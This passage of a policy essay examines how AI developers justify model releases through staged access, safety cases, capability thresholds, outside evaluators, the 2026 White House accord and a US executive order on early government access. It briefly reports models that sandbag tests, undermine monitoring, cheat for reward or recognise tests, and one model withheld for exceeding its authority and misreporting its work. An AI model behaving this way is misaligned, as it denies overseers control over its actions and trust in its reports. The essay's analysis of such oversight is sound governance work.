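A restricted release can also provide evidence that a longer wait would not. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some employees a model trained for long tasks. Their use revealed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, and then restored limited access. Anthropic widened access to its Mythos model in steps, starting with a small group of partners, such as big technology companies and banks, and adding another 150 organisations by June 2 (Fortune, 2026). Either company could have stopped at any step. Publishing a model's weights gives up that option, so a developer should want stronger evidence before doing it, even if the expected benefits and harms look the same.

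### How a safety case fits together

A safety case can combine the different kinds of evidence in one argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries. A safety case divides its main claim into smaller claims that together would make it true. Each smaller claim needs evidence and an assumption that connects the evidence to the claim.

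For M, the main claim might be that giving it to the security staff of 50 hospitals for six months will add less risk than the developer's limit allows. The case can't rest on M being generally unable to break into networks, but it could still include a narrower claim about what M can't do, as in this invented sketch.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Support from a capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
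| The threat model covers every serious route to harm | Incident records, specialists' analysis | Nobody has overlooked an important route | None |
| M can't find unknown flaws in medical devices | Repeated failures on test devices, where a positive control succeeded | Attackers won't draw out much more than the testers did | Direct |
| Filters stop approved accounts from attacking other networks | Failed attacks on the finished product | Real attackers are no more skilled than the testers | Indirect: it shows what the filters have to block |
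| M stays within the network it is told to examine | Conduct tests, logs of internal use | M behaves in hospitals as it did in the tests | None |
| Only approved staff can use M | Identity checks, records of stolen accounts | Thieves will take over accounts about as often as before | None |
| The developer can stop an attack before it does serious damage | Drills with simulated misuse | Real attacks resemble the drills | Indirect: it shows how fast M can work |

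If the main claim requires all six of these claims to be true, it can't be more probable than the least probable one. Suppose the developer is 99% sure of five claims and 80% sure that the filters work. If the claims are independent, the chance that all six are true is about 76%. Perfect evidence for the other five would raise this only to 80%. The developer would therefore gain far more from another attack on the filters than from improving the medical-device tests, though a developer with a good capability team may prefer to work on those tests because it knows how to run them.

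Small doubts also add up. With 99% confidence in each of the six claims, there is about a 6% chance that at least one is false. If a single false claim would make M unsafe, a 6% risk is acceptable for the restricted release in the earlier example but much too high for a general release. Reaching 99% confidence in the whole case would require about 99.8% confidence in each claim.

Defence in depth reduces this problem. If the staff can stop an attack that gets past the filters, a false claim about the filters need not be disastrous. But several claims may depend on the same assumption, for example that M behaves in use as it does in tests, and if that assumption is false, they would all fail.

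Kaur suggests calculating the most each piece of evidence could change our minds, and rejecting any safety case whose stated confidence exceeds what its evidence could provide in total. This would be a useful check, though Kaur isn't confident it will work for real cases, which mix numbers with qualitative argument.

In 2024, Anthropic published hypothetical safety cases for a model whose developers could not rule out that it could cause a catastrophe, or that it could sandbag tests and undermine monitoring. Anthropic noted that the assumption about catastrophic ability did not directly affect the cases. Once a developer no longer argues that its model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, capability results mostly help it judge how strong the rest of the safety case has to be.

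### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's risk reports

OpenAI's guidelines of September 29, 2026 cover safety cases about training. The Indian Express describes their three parts as alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under the guidelines, developers should remove tasks that reward a model for cheating, measure how often models recognise tests, and set levels of recognition that would block further progress. They should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents do and use an alert system that can pause a run automatically.

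The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and exclude both internal and external deployment, so a developer could follow all of them and still have no argument for releasing the finished model. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says new complexity at each level of AI capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. An aircraft maker can use decades of evidence about how wings fail, but some of what a developer learned about its last model may not apply to the next one.

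By November OpenAI was using safety cases and requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, which it says slows its releases. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the critic Zvi Mowshowitz thought the September plan would be far better than current practice if fully implemented, but did not know whether it would be enough.

Anthropic's Risk Reports cover some of the same ground as a safety case, including weaknesses in the evidence. For example, models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A safety case would state the assumption that they don't and link it to the claims about conduct that depend on it, so a reviewer could see which claims fail if the assumption is false. In a general assessment, the reader may have to work out how much a stated limitation should change the conclusion. But a developer can fill in a safety case's diagram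 of claims without thinking hard about any of them, so the format matters less than whether somebody competent has tried to refute the argument.

### Should thresholds be fixed in advance?

A company that has spent a lot of money on a model wants to release it, and its staff can usually find a reason why a worrying result doesn't count. Fixing the threshold and the counting rule beforehand would stop M's developer from choosing between scores of 26 and 11. Kaur recommends that, before seeing any results, developers register the harms they will test for, the rates they need to detect and their decision criteria.

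However, a developer can set a numerical threshold only for something it can measure. Under its framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is measurable and meets other criteria. In April 2025, it left long-range autonomy, sandbagging and undermining safeguards as research categories, for which it was still developing tests. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model exceeded its authority and misreported its work, faults that also fall outside the three tracked categories. It made that decision by judgement, so discretion doesn't always favour the company's commercial interest.

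A proposal OpenAI published on November 30 shows how hard it is to find a good measure of capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate whenever a model was about to pass a set capability limit. OpenAI favours basing the limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity would presumably also miss gains from better scaffolding, which leaves the model unchanged.

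Companies can also change a threshold when they reach it. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI began rewriting its framework as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds, many of which dated from 2023. Anthropic moved away from its earlier commitment to pause. A revision may correct a poor threshold, and OpenAI said it was adding protections during training. But outsiders can't easily tell a correction from an excuse when the change comes just as the old rule would have constrained the company. A developer could help by publishing the result under both the old and new rules, and by applying any looser rule only to later models.

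The dispute is partly about what thresholds are for. A fixed threshold works well for forcing a developer to add protections and explain itself, but much less well for approving a release, because a model below every threshold may still be dangerous in a way nobody thought to measure.

### Who should judge

Developers know the most about their models and have the strongest reasons to release them. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's management makes the final decision. The November post adds that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The post leaves unclear how often this happens and whether either body can stop a release.

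David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he left, argues that the company is not taking enough care as it moves from one launch to the next. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that he wants the kind of redundancy and slow planning found at nuclear plants and busy airports. His former job makes him well informed about how OpenAI prepares its releases, but this is only one person's account.

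Outside evaluators have less to gain from a release, but they may have their own conflict of interest if the developer chooses and pays them. Suppose, for illustration, that an evaluator would approve 95% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones. A safe system is then 9.5 times as likely to be approved as an unsafe one. If the hope of being hired again leads the evaluator to approve 40% of unsafe systems, a safe system is only about 2.4 times as likely to be approved. This can happen without anyone lying, because the evaluator may accept a narrower test or a shorter deadline, or give the developer the benefit of the doubt on an ambiguous result. Firms that sell protection against AI risks have an incentive to judge systems unsafe.

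Kaur points out that better methods can't remove a conflict of interest, and wants independent evaluators to judge whether a test could support the developer's claim. They would catch tests that found nothing worrying but were too short or too easy. It would also help if someone other than the developer chose the evaluator, and if the evaluator could publish whatever it found. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. Common standards would make it harder for a developer to choose a lenient evaluator, but a body that developers set up and fund would also need to be independent of them.

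### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a voluntary, one-page document, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company agrees to have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and ensures the company corrects any problems.

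Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. Companies will meet to develop standards. Until those standards exist, two auditors could examine similar models in different ways and produce results that aren't comparable.

In the wording reproduced by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". A filter intended to catch 90% of attacks meets that standard if it catches 90%, even if the remaining 10% make the model too dangerous to release. That wording does not make the auditor responsible for deciding how much risk is acceptable. The company still makes that decision, although the board committee gives people outside the management a formal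 part in overseeing it. The signatories also say it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops.

### Early access for the government

The White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives the US government a voluntary way to test models early. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) says that the order does not require licensing or safety tests, or give the government a veto over launches. Section 3 of the order expressly rules out reading it as authority for a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement.

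Under the order, developers may give the government access to a model for "up to 30 days" before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the order doesn't define that term. The period can be as short as a day, and it ends with the restricted release, which may come well before a public one, although people often describe the order as giving the government 30 days before public release. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14.

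The framework applies only to "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency designates using a classified test of advanced cyber ability. A model that could help make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. The order also sets no standard for safeguards or for the model's conduct, and doesn't specify what should follow from a bad result. Its main purpose is to find and repair software flaws before attackers can use them. It directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

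Government testers don't depend on the developer for their next contract, and they may know more about hostile states than any private evaluator. But the government has its own interests. The order's stated aims include cultivating America's advanced AI capabilities as well as protecting its networks, and an agency that wants to use a model may judge it less strictly. Outsiders can't check how officials balance these aims while the threshold is classified. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), AI policy advocates asked the president on September 9 to publish the review framework, which the government was also keeping confidential.

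Ten days after the order, the government used export controls to suspend foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order's limits on mandatory approval apply only to its section on frontier models, so officials could still use other powers. Without a published limit on acceptable risk, neither Anthropic nor the public could tell how much evidence was needed to reverse the suspension.
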